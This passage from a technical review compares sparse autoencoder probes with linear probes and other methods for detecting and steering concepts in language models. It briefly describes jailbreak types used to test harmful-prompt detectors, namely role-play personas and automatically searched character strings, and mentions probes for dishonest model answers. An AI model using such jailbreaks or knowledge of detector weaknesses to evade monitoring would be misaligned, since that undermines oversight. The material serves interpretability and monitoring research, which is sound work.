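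The most reasonable complaint about the design is that it tests only one layer. In the discussion under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a reader pointed out that a model might represent some concepts cleanly at a layer other than layer 20. An ordinary probe at layer 20 could still detect such a concept by combining many weakly related cues, but a probe limited to 16 latents could not. The reader suggested trying each method at several layers. Another participant agreed that the fixed layer favours ordinary probes somewhat but expected the effect to be small, though nobody in the exchange had measured it.

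Kantamneni and colleagues also raise the possibility that even a probe built on a model's true concepts would have only a slight advantage over an ordinary one, which is close to Sam Marks's objection.

### Few labels, unbalanced classes and wrong labels

SAE probes are least likely to help when data is plentiful, because an ordinary probe has enough examples to find a good direction without them. The researchers therefore made the data worse in several ways.

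| Condition | What varied | How they compared methods | Effect of using SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Nothing | Choice by validation score | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Choice by validation score | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive | Choice by validation score | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 per cent of labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | No meaningful gain at any level |
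| Shifted data | Eight altered test sets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because validation data are unreliable there. If half the labels are wrong, a method may score well on validation only because it has learned the errors.

The result for scarce data is the most surprising, since a ready-made latent should help most when labels are few. But finding that latent can take more labels than expected, because many latents in a large dictionary fit a small sample by luck. With ten positive and ten negative examples, the best of 16,384 latents unrelated to the concept and to one another would typically have an AUROC of about 0.96. With 100 examples of each kind, the best would reach only about 0.66. Most real latents are inactive on any small set of texts, so fewer could fit by luck, but the problem remains.

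At the smallest sizes, the validation scores also barely helped the practitioner choose a method, because most methods had perfect scores. The researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe, so it was usually chosen. The comparison was therefore nearly direct, and SAEs still produced no gain on average.

A developer looking for rare misbehaviour may have thousands of harmless transcripts and only a handful of confirmed bad ones, a share well below the 5 per cent at which the imbalance test stopped. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with one to ten positive examples to detect spam emails using Gemma 2 9B and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B on the MASK benchmark. They tried linear probes, attention-pooled probes, a simple comparison with the class averages, and SAE probes with 1,024 latents.

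The main finding was that discarding negative examples to balance the classes makes probes worse when positives are this rare. Using 1,750 harmless emails, rather than only as many as there were spam emails, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. On MASK, using 340 honest answers raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was close to zero. The extra negatives probably help because a probe has to subtract irrelevant variation, and they give a much better estimate of how ordinary activations vary.

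The probes also improved when GPT-4o mini wrote extra spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 with synthetic emails made performance worse, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style.

Spam is an easy concept, and some of the MASK answers labelled as lies may be closer to acting than lying, so these results may not carry over to subtle misbehaviour. But extra negatives take almost no effort to add and require no SAE. Arguments for SAEs based on scarce labels should include a comparison with probes that use these methods.

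### Prompts unlike the training data

For the shifted-data test, Kantamneni and colleagues trained detectors on the original versions of eight tasks and scored them on 300 altered examples from each. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

The task was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent, automatically labeled as mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. In a test with the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent was most active on English and completely inactive on French. It detected an English phrase, although its label described a concept that any language could express.

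Sam Marks had suggested that a fair test should let people use their knowledge of the latents. The researchers tried something close to this on three tasks where SAE probes had transferred badly. For each task, they took the top eight latents, had a language model describe them, and had another model, OpenAI's o1, rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the AUROC on altered examples by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a task about whether a passage answers a question. These gains were small compared with what the probes had lost, so irrelevant latents caused only part of the problem. A bigger cause was that relevant latents also failed on new text.

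In the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, checked them on 1,014 more of the same kind, and then tested them on 3,850 that were deliberately different. The harmful training prompts included four jailbreaks. Three asked the model to play a role, such as an arrogant genius, and the fourth added a string of characters found by an automated search. Two other jailbreaks appeared only in the test. Where there was a choice, the team put the weaker jailbreaks in the training data to make the test harder.

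The harmless prompts that contained harmful text also differed between training and test. In training, some asked how many words the text contained, or put a harmful instruction in a numbered list and told the model to ignore that item. In the test, they asked for the text in capitals or for synonyms of its key words, so a detector that had only memorised the training disguises would have failed.

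The linear probe scored 0.999 on these prompts. The best single latent could not properly separate even the training prompts. Classifiers with about 20 latents could, and they also scored nearly perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. But when the jailbreaks changed, their scores fell more than the linear probe's, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team got similar results whether it chose the latents by the difference between class averages or by a regression with an L1 penalty. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent then came close to the probe.

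The linear probe scored 0.999, so the SAE probes could at best tie with it. A harder task might have shown an advantage for SAEs. The linear probe also benefited from the SAEs, because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove spurious cues from the training data. But the SAE probes had the same cleaned data and still did worse, so neither point does much to support them as detectors.

Apollo Research compared the two methods on deception in 2025. According to Smith and colleagues, its linear probes also did better than SAE probes. This extends the result to a concept that matters a great deal for safety, but the doubts about Apollo's labels, which came from the instructions in the prompt, apply here too. If the linear probes were partly detecting those instructions, they may have outperformed SAE probes at detecting instructions rather than deception.

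### One latent, several or all of them

Whether a probe or a sparse autoencoder detects a concept better depends heavily on how many latents the classifier may use. A study of a very different kind of model shows this well, because it tested both extremes on the same activations.

Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Its trunk processes the amino acid sequence, and its diffusion module generates the atoms' positions. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether each amino acid belongs to a helix, a strand or neither. They trained SAEs with 2,048 latents, without labels, on activations from about 84,000 proteins, then scored each detector by F1.

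At the end of the trunk, a probe on raw activations scored 0.85 for helices, and the best single latent scored 0.73. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. But a probe on all 2,048 latents kept about 97 per cent of the raw probe's score, so the SAE had preserved nearly all the information about these concepts without putting any of them in one latent.

The true gap between the raw probe and a single latent is probably wider than the measured one. The researchers scored the probe on proteins it had not seen, but they chose and scored each latent on the same proteins, so some latents will have looked good by luck. Single latents scored only about 0.03 higher than single neurons on average in the trunk, and no higher in the diffusion module.

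The probe on all latents did less well in the diffusion module, where it reached about 82 per cent of the raw probe's score. This suggests that single latents did poorly in the trunk mostly because the concept was spread over many latents, whereas in the diffusion module the SAE had also made much of the concept harder for a probe to detect.

Here is how the three tests compare across the two studies.

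| Latents allowed | What a good score would mean | Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B | Helices and strands in the Boltz-1 trunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The dictionary has a latent for the concept | Could not fit the training prompts | 0.12 to 0.31 below the raw probe |
| A few | A short list that people can read is enough | Near-perfect on familiar prompts, worse on new jailbreaks | Not tested |
| All | The encoder has kept the information | Not tested, but a probe on reconstructions lost 0.048 on new jailbreaks | About 97 per cent of the raw probe's score |

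Both rows are accurate, so defenders of SAEs can cite the bottom one and critics the top one. But a tie in the bottom row is not much of a reason to use an SAE as a detector. A probe on all the latents of a large SAE needs far more weights than an ordinary probe, too many for anyone to read, and the SAE has to be trained first. People hoped that SAE probes would be readable and have fewer chances to overfit, but they have these advantages only when the list of latents is short.

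SAE codes and raw activations have also tied in tests on text when the classifier can use the whole code. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained logistic probes on eight text-classification datasets and reports an average score of 92.21 for both SAE codes and raw activations. An alternative that searches for the best sparse code for each activation, instead of computing it in one pass through an encoder, scored 92.38, a difference too small to matter in practice. The paper has a corrigendum for these results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

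The Boltz-1 study also shows that missing labels can make a good detector look poor. One source of labels, SwissProt, records only helices confirmed by experiment. The helix probe's best F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.41 when it was scored against SwissProt instead of complete labels, although the activations were identical. About 90 per cent of its apparent false alarms were real helices that SwissProt had not recorded. Two studies that report very different F1 scores may therefore differ mainly in how complete their labels are.

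### When the evidence is spread across a prompt

Anthropic got a more favourable result for SAEs in 2024, in work it presented as preliminary. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tried to detect prompts that sought help with biological weapons. They used a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and trained the SAEs on extra biology text to get more detailed biology latents.

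The detectors used either the last token or the whole prompt. The whole-prompt detectors took each latent's highest strength at any token, which is called max-pooling. Max-pooled latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on synthetic prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Real misuse would also come from people, so the result on human-written prompts may be more relevant to practice, although a real attacker might write quite differently from the people who wrote the test.

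The best result for SAEs came from a test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and encodings such as base64. The classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier on raw activations. In one example, a student used text-message spelling to ask about complications of pneumonia. The classifier on latents still marked the question as harmless, while the one on raw activations changed its answer.

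The baselines were weaker than they could have been. Bricken and colleagues compared max-pooled latents with raw activations from the last token, and with raw activations max-pooled one entry at a time. Pooling each entry separately makes little sense because it mixes entries from different tokens' activations. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the concept's direction is (0.6, 0.8). The tokens' readings along that direction are 1.8 and 3.2, but max-pooling the entries gives (3, 4), which has a reading of 5. Max-pooling a latent avoids this problem because the encoder computes each token's reading before the pooling.

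Kantamneni and colleagues repeated this comparison on 60 of their tasks and added a better baseline. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both used only the last token, the SAE probes won 2.2 per cent of the time. Max-pooling the latents raised this to 19.6 per cent. The researchers then gave the ordinary probes attention pooling and let both sides choose between one token and many, which lowered the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7 per cent.

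One of the tasks was to tell whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. The ordinary probe on the last token scored 0.780, the best SAE probe scored 0.805, and the attention-pooled probe, which uses the whole text, scored 0.872. Most of the SAE probe's advantage over the last-token probe on this task probably came from using the whole text rather than from the latents.

The same thing could explain Anthropic's results on synthetic prompts, but Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this without access to Anthropic's data. Bricken and colleagues themselves suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier. It is less clear that better pooling would remove the gap on translated and encoded prompts, since a probe that has learned the wrong direction from English text will still use that direction however well it weights the tokens. For now, that gap is some of the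 better evidence for SAEs, but it comes from a single preliminary study.

This result also seems to conflict with the living-room latent, which was inactive on French. Both could be right, because a general concept such as dangerous pathogens may have latents that work in many languages, while a common household phrase may have one that works only in English. The extra biology text used to train Anthropic's SAEs may also have helped.

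Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that classifiers on SAE latents did better than ordinary ones. Their latent classifiers used all the latents, pooled across the text and each reduced to "on" or "off", while their ordinary classifiers used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues reduced pooled latents in the same way, their SAE probes got worse, so the on/off reduction is unlikely to explain why the two groups disagree.

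*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that these positive and negative results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies differ in how they pool tokens, which latents they use, which classifier they fit and which baseline they compare against. The survey warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, because no study has varied these choices one at a time across all the datasets. Still, the attention-pooling experiment is direct evidence that the choice of baseline can account for much of an apparent advantage.

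### From synthetic messages to real ones

The most practical evidence for SAE probes comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agent. Goodfire could not train on real customers' details for privacy reasons, so it trained the detectors on synthetic messages in English and Japanese. The detectors had to work on real messages, which varied more in format and length.

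Goodfire ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on one of the model's middle layers, using English and Japanese web text. It then trained classifiers to mark each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. In most of the other tests, a detector instead gives one answer for a whole text.

The detectors on latents missed fewer personal details in real messages than the detectors on raw activations, and their performance fell much less from synthetic to real data. Goodfire also tested two attention probes, one on raw activations and one on latents, with many settings. They performed better on real messages than the other detectors on raw activations, but not as well as the SAE probe.

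DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task, tied with the SAE probe when a detector had to mark exactly the right tokens and beat it when marking at least half of them was enough. Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning may be the better choice in some cases, but points out that adding another probe to a model that is already running takes very little extra compute.

The choice of classifier makes the comparison with raw activations harder to interpret. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees) and XGBoost (which also combines decision trees). It reports the best classifier for each input, which was a random forest for latents and XGBoost for raw activations, along with a random forest on raw activations. All the main detectors on raw activations, except the attention probe, were therefore built from decision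 trees.

Decision trees are better suited to SAE latents than to raw activations. A tree usually splits on one input at a time, such as whether entry 12 is above 0.5. Suppose a concept is present whenever the sum of two entries is above 1. On a graph of the two entries, the boundary is a diagonal line, which a tree can only approximate with horizontal and vertical steps. If an SAE has a latent that tracks the sum, the tree needs only one split. A logistic regression can represent the same boundary using the raw entries.

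If Goodfire chose XGBoost because it did best on synthetic messages, the company may have passed over a logistic regression that would have done better on real ones. But the use of trees probably doesn't explain all of the SAE probe's advantage. An attention probe can follow a diagonal boundary, because it takes weighted sums across all the entries, and it still did worse than the SAE probe on real messages. The attention probe may have overfitted the synthetic data in some other way, since it has more parameters to fit than a plain linear probe.

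Goodfire was surprised by its own result and offers several explanations:

- The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier tests.
- The SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation has entries, while most earlier studies used about 32 times as many. A smaller dictionary may split concepts less.
- The detectors marked single tokens instead of whole prompts.
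- Much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

The last explanation has some support. On synthetic data, the SAE probes did better than raw activations in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. Those runs used different SAEs, and the Japanese run also used a different version of Llama, so the differences in results may not be due to language alone.

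The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. In their spam test, Tyagi and Heimersheim found that an SAE with about 262,000 latents did worse than one with about 16,000, which fits Goodfire's explanation. But the smaller SAE also had a higher L0, which tends to help. Across 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found only a very slight advantage for smaller dictionaries, so size alone probably doesn't account for a large difference.

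Goodfire also disagrees with the larger study about the effect of wrong labels. It deliberately mislabelled between 1 and 50 per cent of its training examples, labelling one kind of personal detail as another, and found that SAE probes generally did better than probes on raw activations, even in English. Most of those comparisons used random forests for both kinds of probe, so they have the same problem with trees. Kantamneni and colleagues used logistic regression for both and found no advantage for SAE probes.

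Anthropic and Goodfire both trained an SAE on text that suited the task, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used public SAEs. This difference could matter more than any of the details above. Both also found the clearest advantage for SAEs when the test data differed a lot from the training data. A well-matched SAE might therefore be useful when a detector must work on text that nobody could label in advance. The harmful-intent study counts against this, because its SAEs still did worse than a linear probe on new jailbreaks after being fine-tuned on conversations, and even on the labelled prompts themselves.

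Goodfire sells interpretability tools and wrote the report with its customer, so an independent replication would be valuable. The most useful addition would be a regularised logistic regression on the raw activations, scored on the same real messages. If the regression matched the SAE probe, the probe's advantage probably came from the choice of classifier. If the regression fell well short, the result would be the strongest case so far of an SAE helping to detect a concept that people already knew how to name and label.

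## Steering or removing a known concept

Once a method has found a direction for a concept, researchers can use it to steer the model, which means editing the activations as the model runs to bring the concept into the text or keep it out. Steering tests how much the direction influences the output, which may be little even when the direction detects the concept accurately.

### Adding a vector and clamping a latent

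The simplest edit adds a multiple of one direction to the activation at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The direction $w$ can come from a difference in means, a linear probe or the decoder of an SAE latent, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. If $\alpha$ is too small, the output doesn't visibly change, but if it is too large, the later layers receive such an unusual activation that the text becomes incoherent.

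An SAE also allows a second kind of edit, called clamping, which fixes a latent's strength at a chosen value $c$:

1. Encode the activation $h$ as the code $z$, decode it to get the reconstruction $\hat h$, and keep the error $e = h - \hat h$.
2. Replace the strength $z_i$ of the chosen latent with $c$, leaving the other latents alone.
3. Decode the edited code and add $e$ back.

Everything except the chosen latent cancels, so the result is

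$$h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

Clamping therefore also adds a multiple of a direction, but the amount depends on how active the latent already was. In the earlier example, the latent for French legal text had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a strength of 5.16 on the activation (3, 4.2). Clamping it to 10 adds 4.84 times the direction, which gives about (5.9, 8.1). On a token where the latent was inactive, the same clamp would add 10 times the direction. Clamping to 0 removes the latent's contribution and leaves the reconstruction error, (−0.096, 0.072).

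Without the error added back, the model would run on the SAE's reconstruction at every token, so steering would also remove everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct.

### How AxBench compared the methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of steering methods. The researchers used two layers each from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of the four layers, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

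The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples by working the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. The negative examples were Gemma's answers to other instructions. The detection test had about 72 examples per concept and included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For the concept of river banks, a hard negative might be about a savings bank.

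Because different models wrote the positive and the ordinary negative examples, a detector could do fairly well by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style. A classifier that used only word counts, not activations, had an AUROC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues note that it exploits statistical biases in the generated text. The benchmark's detection scores are therefore weaker evidence than they look, and its steering scores are more interesting.

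For steering, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while each method tried to bring the concept in. GPT-4o-mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 score 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 score 0 despite an ordinary mean of 1.33. Jørgensen and Hansen later used the same scoring when they steered a model with a latent for China and asked it what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall, which earned 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 0 overall.

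Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering direction. They chose the best one for each concept on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. These are the averages over the four settings:

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model to include or rate the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | Not tested | 0.741 |
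| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights | Not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, by its label | Uses the latent that supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, by examples | Picks the best detector in the dictionary | 0.917 | 0.157 |
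| Linear artificial tomography | Finds the main direction of difference between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| First principal component | Finds where positive examples vary most | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Trains a direction to classify | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Trains a vector to make positive answers likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The figure for full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts, because it was expensive to run.

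Prompting scored by far the highest, especially on the larger model, where it reached about 1.07. The SAE latents steered poorly, as did most of the supervised directions. The linear probe was one of the worst directions for steering even though it was one of the best detectors, which fits the earlier distinction between a filter and a pattern.

In the two SAE rows, using the labelled examples to pick a better latent raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. Evidently, a latent that tracks a concept well does not always make the model write about it. Wu and colleagues also tried clamping the latents instead of adding their directions, and the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

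### A direction trained for both jobs

ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, is Wu and colleagues' own method. It learns a single direction $w$ that has to detect the concept and produce it. The reading at token $i$ is

$$r_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i)$$

During training, the method takes the average $\bar r$ of the $k$ largest readings in a text and adds $\bar r\,w$ to the activation at every token. It then adjusts $w$ to minimise

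$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} |r_i|$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example answer, and the model computes the probabilities with the edited activations. The first sum is smaller when adding $w$ makes the model more likely to write answers containing the concept. The second pushes the readings outside the top $k$ towards zero, so the direction has to respond to a few tokens and ignore the rest. An ordinary probe's training never checks what happens when someone adds the direction back.

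The data for one concept cost about $0.008, so examples for 16,000 concepts, the size of a small SAE dictionary, would cost about $130. The method needs the concept's name first. Wu and colleagues also trained a Gemma model to turn a written description directly into a direction, without any examples. For new concepts at layer 20 of the 9B model, the detection score hardly changed (0.965 compared with 0.966). The steering score fell from 0.630 to 0.466, still well above the SAE latents' 0.191.

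Someone who can describe a concept in a sentence can get a direction for it straight away, so a ready-made dictionary offers much less added convenience when the concept is known. But GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training answers and rated the results, so some of ReFT-r1's advantage may come from learning to produce the kind of answer GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The fine-tuned models may have benefited in the same way.

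### The case for the SAEs

Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels were part of the problem. Automatic labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and a wrong label hurts the SAE more than the other methods. Suppose a latent responds to league tables but is labelled "sport". The supervised methods learn sport from examples about it, while the SAE steers towards league tables and gets a low rating for "sport".

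In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal based on better labels. They used the matching method described earlier, which names each latent after the Stack Exchange tag it fits best, on 11 forums, including cooking, law and physics, at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, they tried 20 clamping strengths and chose among them by cross-validation on 20 instructions.

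On several forums, the latents scored close to AxBench's LoRA result of about 0.6 on the 9B model, but prompting still scored higher. When steered with a latent for alcohol, the model translated "good evening" into French correctly and then added a warning about excessive drinking, an answer that scored 1.5.

As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' Neuronpedia labels. The scores were about as low as AxBench's, so the new procedure hadn't just inflated every score. The procedure also used clamping, which had done worse than addition in AxBench, so clamping doesn't explain the improvement.

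### How far the comparison is like for like

The rebuttal and the benchmark tested different concepts. AxBench sampled concepts from the list of labels, including those whose latents were poor. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only their best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. Their average describes the latents a careful user would choose, which is reasonable to measure but differs from what AxBench measured.

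The new concepts also seem to be easier. Prompting scored higher on them too, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model interprets simple tags better than the old labels. "Baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a typical automatically generated description of a latent. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not rerun LoRA on the tags, so LoRA might have improved as well.

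Using labels to choose the latent combines a targeted method with an untargeted one. Anyone with enough tagged posts to identify a baseball latent could also use them to compute a difference-in-means direction. Jørgensen and Hansen did not test that direction on their tags. I would most like to see it compared with the latent, because that would show whether the dictionary adds anything once the labels exist.

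Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each latent, and they describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the AxBench strength separately for each concept, so the two procedures were probably more alike than Jørgensen and Hansen imply in their rebuttal. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more instructions to choose each strength.

Some of the rebuttal still holds despite these objections. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the latents their method selected steered better than random ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels, which easier names can't explain. The ratings for including the concept, which depend most directly on the label, were also nearly as high as with prompting. Finally, they tuned the method without using layer 17 or four of the forums.

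So a good selection procedure can find latents that steer much better than AxBench's average. Testing the claim in the rebuttal's title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, requires giving the baselines the same concepts and labels. The results may also be specific to Gemma, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with public SAEs.

The language model that rates the answers is another source of error. It gave a concept score of 0 when a latent labelled "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. It also gave a 0 when a latent for Spain made the model write a code comment in Spanish. Such mistakes could affect every method, perhaps especially those that introduce a concept indirectly.

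### Choosing latents by what they do

People usually pick a latent by reading the texts that activate it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that this is the wrong way to choose latents for steering, and instead score each latent by its effect on the output.

They start with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to a latent's decoder direction. This gives a list of the tokens that the direction seems to promote. They then run the neutral prompt "In my experience," with the latent strongly amplified and check whether the model has become likely to produce one of the top 20 tokens on that list. For the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions,

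$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is its rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without it. It takes very little computation and no labelled examples.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activated strongly on the word "primary" but had an output score close to zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 for words about hair, and at a suitable strength the model wrote about a girl whose "hair was a mess" in fairly normal prose.

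Latents in the first half of the network mostly behaved like the first example, and those in the last third like the second. Few latents did both jobs well. The difference between layers makes sense because early layers are still processing what the text is about, while late layers are close to producing the next-token prediction.

Arad and colleagues then tested the score on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, keeping only the latents above a threshold:

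| Latents kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's headline two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing the filtered latents with AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered scores in the first row, the gain is 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable rater could explain why their unfiltered scores were much higher than the published ones. At layer 31 the two unfiltered scores differ by a factor of nearly three, so modest gaps between AxBench results from different papers are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

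Filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the evaluation, so the filtered SAE scores cover only the concepts whose latents passed. The published scores for ReFT-r1 and difference in means cover all the concepts. The filter helps a user choose which latents to try, but someone who needs to steer towards a concept whose latent failed still has to find another latent or another method.

Other selection rules may work better than the output score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selects latents by how they change the model's confidence in its tokens, and reports better steering on all three models tested. Jørgensen and Hansen used the output score as one of their filters and found that it added only a little once they had matched latents to tags.

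### Why detecting a concept is different from producing it

Even a latent with a large effect may not have the same effect in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the scores for every possible next token changed. If a latent had one fixed effect, these changes would all point in the same direction. Few latents came close to this in the three kinds of SAE they studied at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

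In their explanation, Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like latents, which carry information, from pointer-like latents, which help with an operation. A value-like latent for Paris would carry roughly the same information in a question about capitals and in one about holidays. A pointer-like latent might help the model repeat whatever word came after a phrase last time. If that word was "enlarged", removing the latent makes "enlarged" less likely. In the next prompt the word might be "chair", so the latent does the same job in both prompts without being tied to a particular output word.

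The researchers used tasks such as copying from random word lists and applying rules about made-up categories to find pointer-like latents. These latents mostly had scattered effects with no simple pattern. Value-like latents had more orderly effects, but these usually covered several directions rather than one.

Adding a pointer-like latent's direction to an unrelated prompt is therefore unlikely to have a predictable effect, even if the latent has a clear label. The finding is less discouraging for value-like latents. A baseball latent could promote "pitcher" in one sentence and "innings" in another, which the study would count as several directions, but it could still be good for steering. The study also measured the effect of removing latents, and strongly amplifying them might have different effects.

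### Swapping one fact without disturbing others

Hoang and colleagues took their value-like latents from RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can isolate one fact about something. For example, the model reads a prompt about the country Paris is in, and the researcher replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from a prompt about Tokyo. If the method has isolated the country, the model's answer changes to "Japan", while its answers about the language and continent of Paris stay the same.

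A supervised way to do this is distributed alignment search, which trains one or more directions on the swaps themselves. With one direction $w$ of length 1, a base activation $h_b$ and a source activation $h_s$, the swap is

$$h_b' = h_b + (w \cdot h_s - w \cdot h_b)\,w$$

Suppose $w$ is (0.6, 0.8), the base is (3, 1) and the source is (−1, 2). The base then has a reading of 2.6 and the source has a reading of 1.0. The swap subtracts $1.6w$ from the base, giving (2.04, −0.28), which has the source's reading of 1.0. The part of the base perpendicular to $w$ doesn't change. Training adjusts $w$ until such swaps produce the right answers.

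With an SAE, the researcher instead swaps the strengths of chosen latents. The version of RAVEL in *SAEBench* uses labelled swaps to learn which latents to include, aiming for as few as possible. Hoang and colleagues report that, for the country of a city, this procedure selected 12,900 of the about 65,000 latents in one SAE, 2,828 in a TopK SAE of the same size, and 3,654 in a third type.

These latents make up between 4 and 20 per cent of the dictionary, for one fact about cities. Many of them probably respond to particular places, so only a few would be active on any one prompt. The procedure also may not have found the smallest possible set. Even so, the result is far from a single latent for "country".

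Alignment search can learn any direction, while an SAE user has to choose one from the dictionary. This freedom makes it easier to find a direction that works on the training swaps by accident, so the test has to use cities that were not used in training.

### Steering with many latents

If concepts are spread over many latents, the problem may be steering with only one at a time. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied methods that use labelled positive and negative texts to choose a large set of latents. The methods weight each latent's decoder direction by the latent's average strength, combine the weighted directions into one vector, and add that vector to the activation.

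The tasks were to resolve conflicts between the prompt and what the model had learned, change the sentiment of its writing, and make its output less toxic. The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column shows results for the latents whose average strength differed most between the two sets of texts.

| Model and task | No steering | Difference in means on activations | Probe direction | Many SAE latents |
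|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 |

The latents did better than the ordinary difference in means in five of the six rows. This comparison is fairer than the one in the rebuttal of AxBench, because every method learned from contrasting examples of the same behaviour. The ordinary difference in means includes every accidental difference between the two sets of texts, and keeping only the latents that differ most may remove some of these.

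Part of the gain could come from steering harder. On Llama's sentiment task, where the gap was largest, the fluency score was 3.98 with the latents and 4.37 with the ordinary difference in means. The other gaps came with smaller losses of fluency, except on Llama's conflict task, which had no fluency score.

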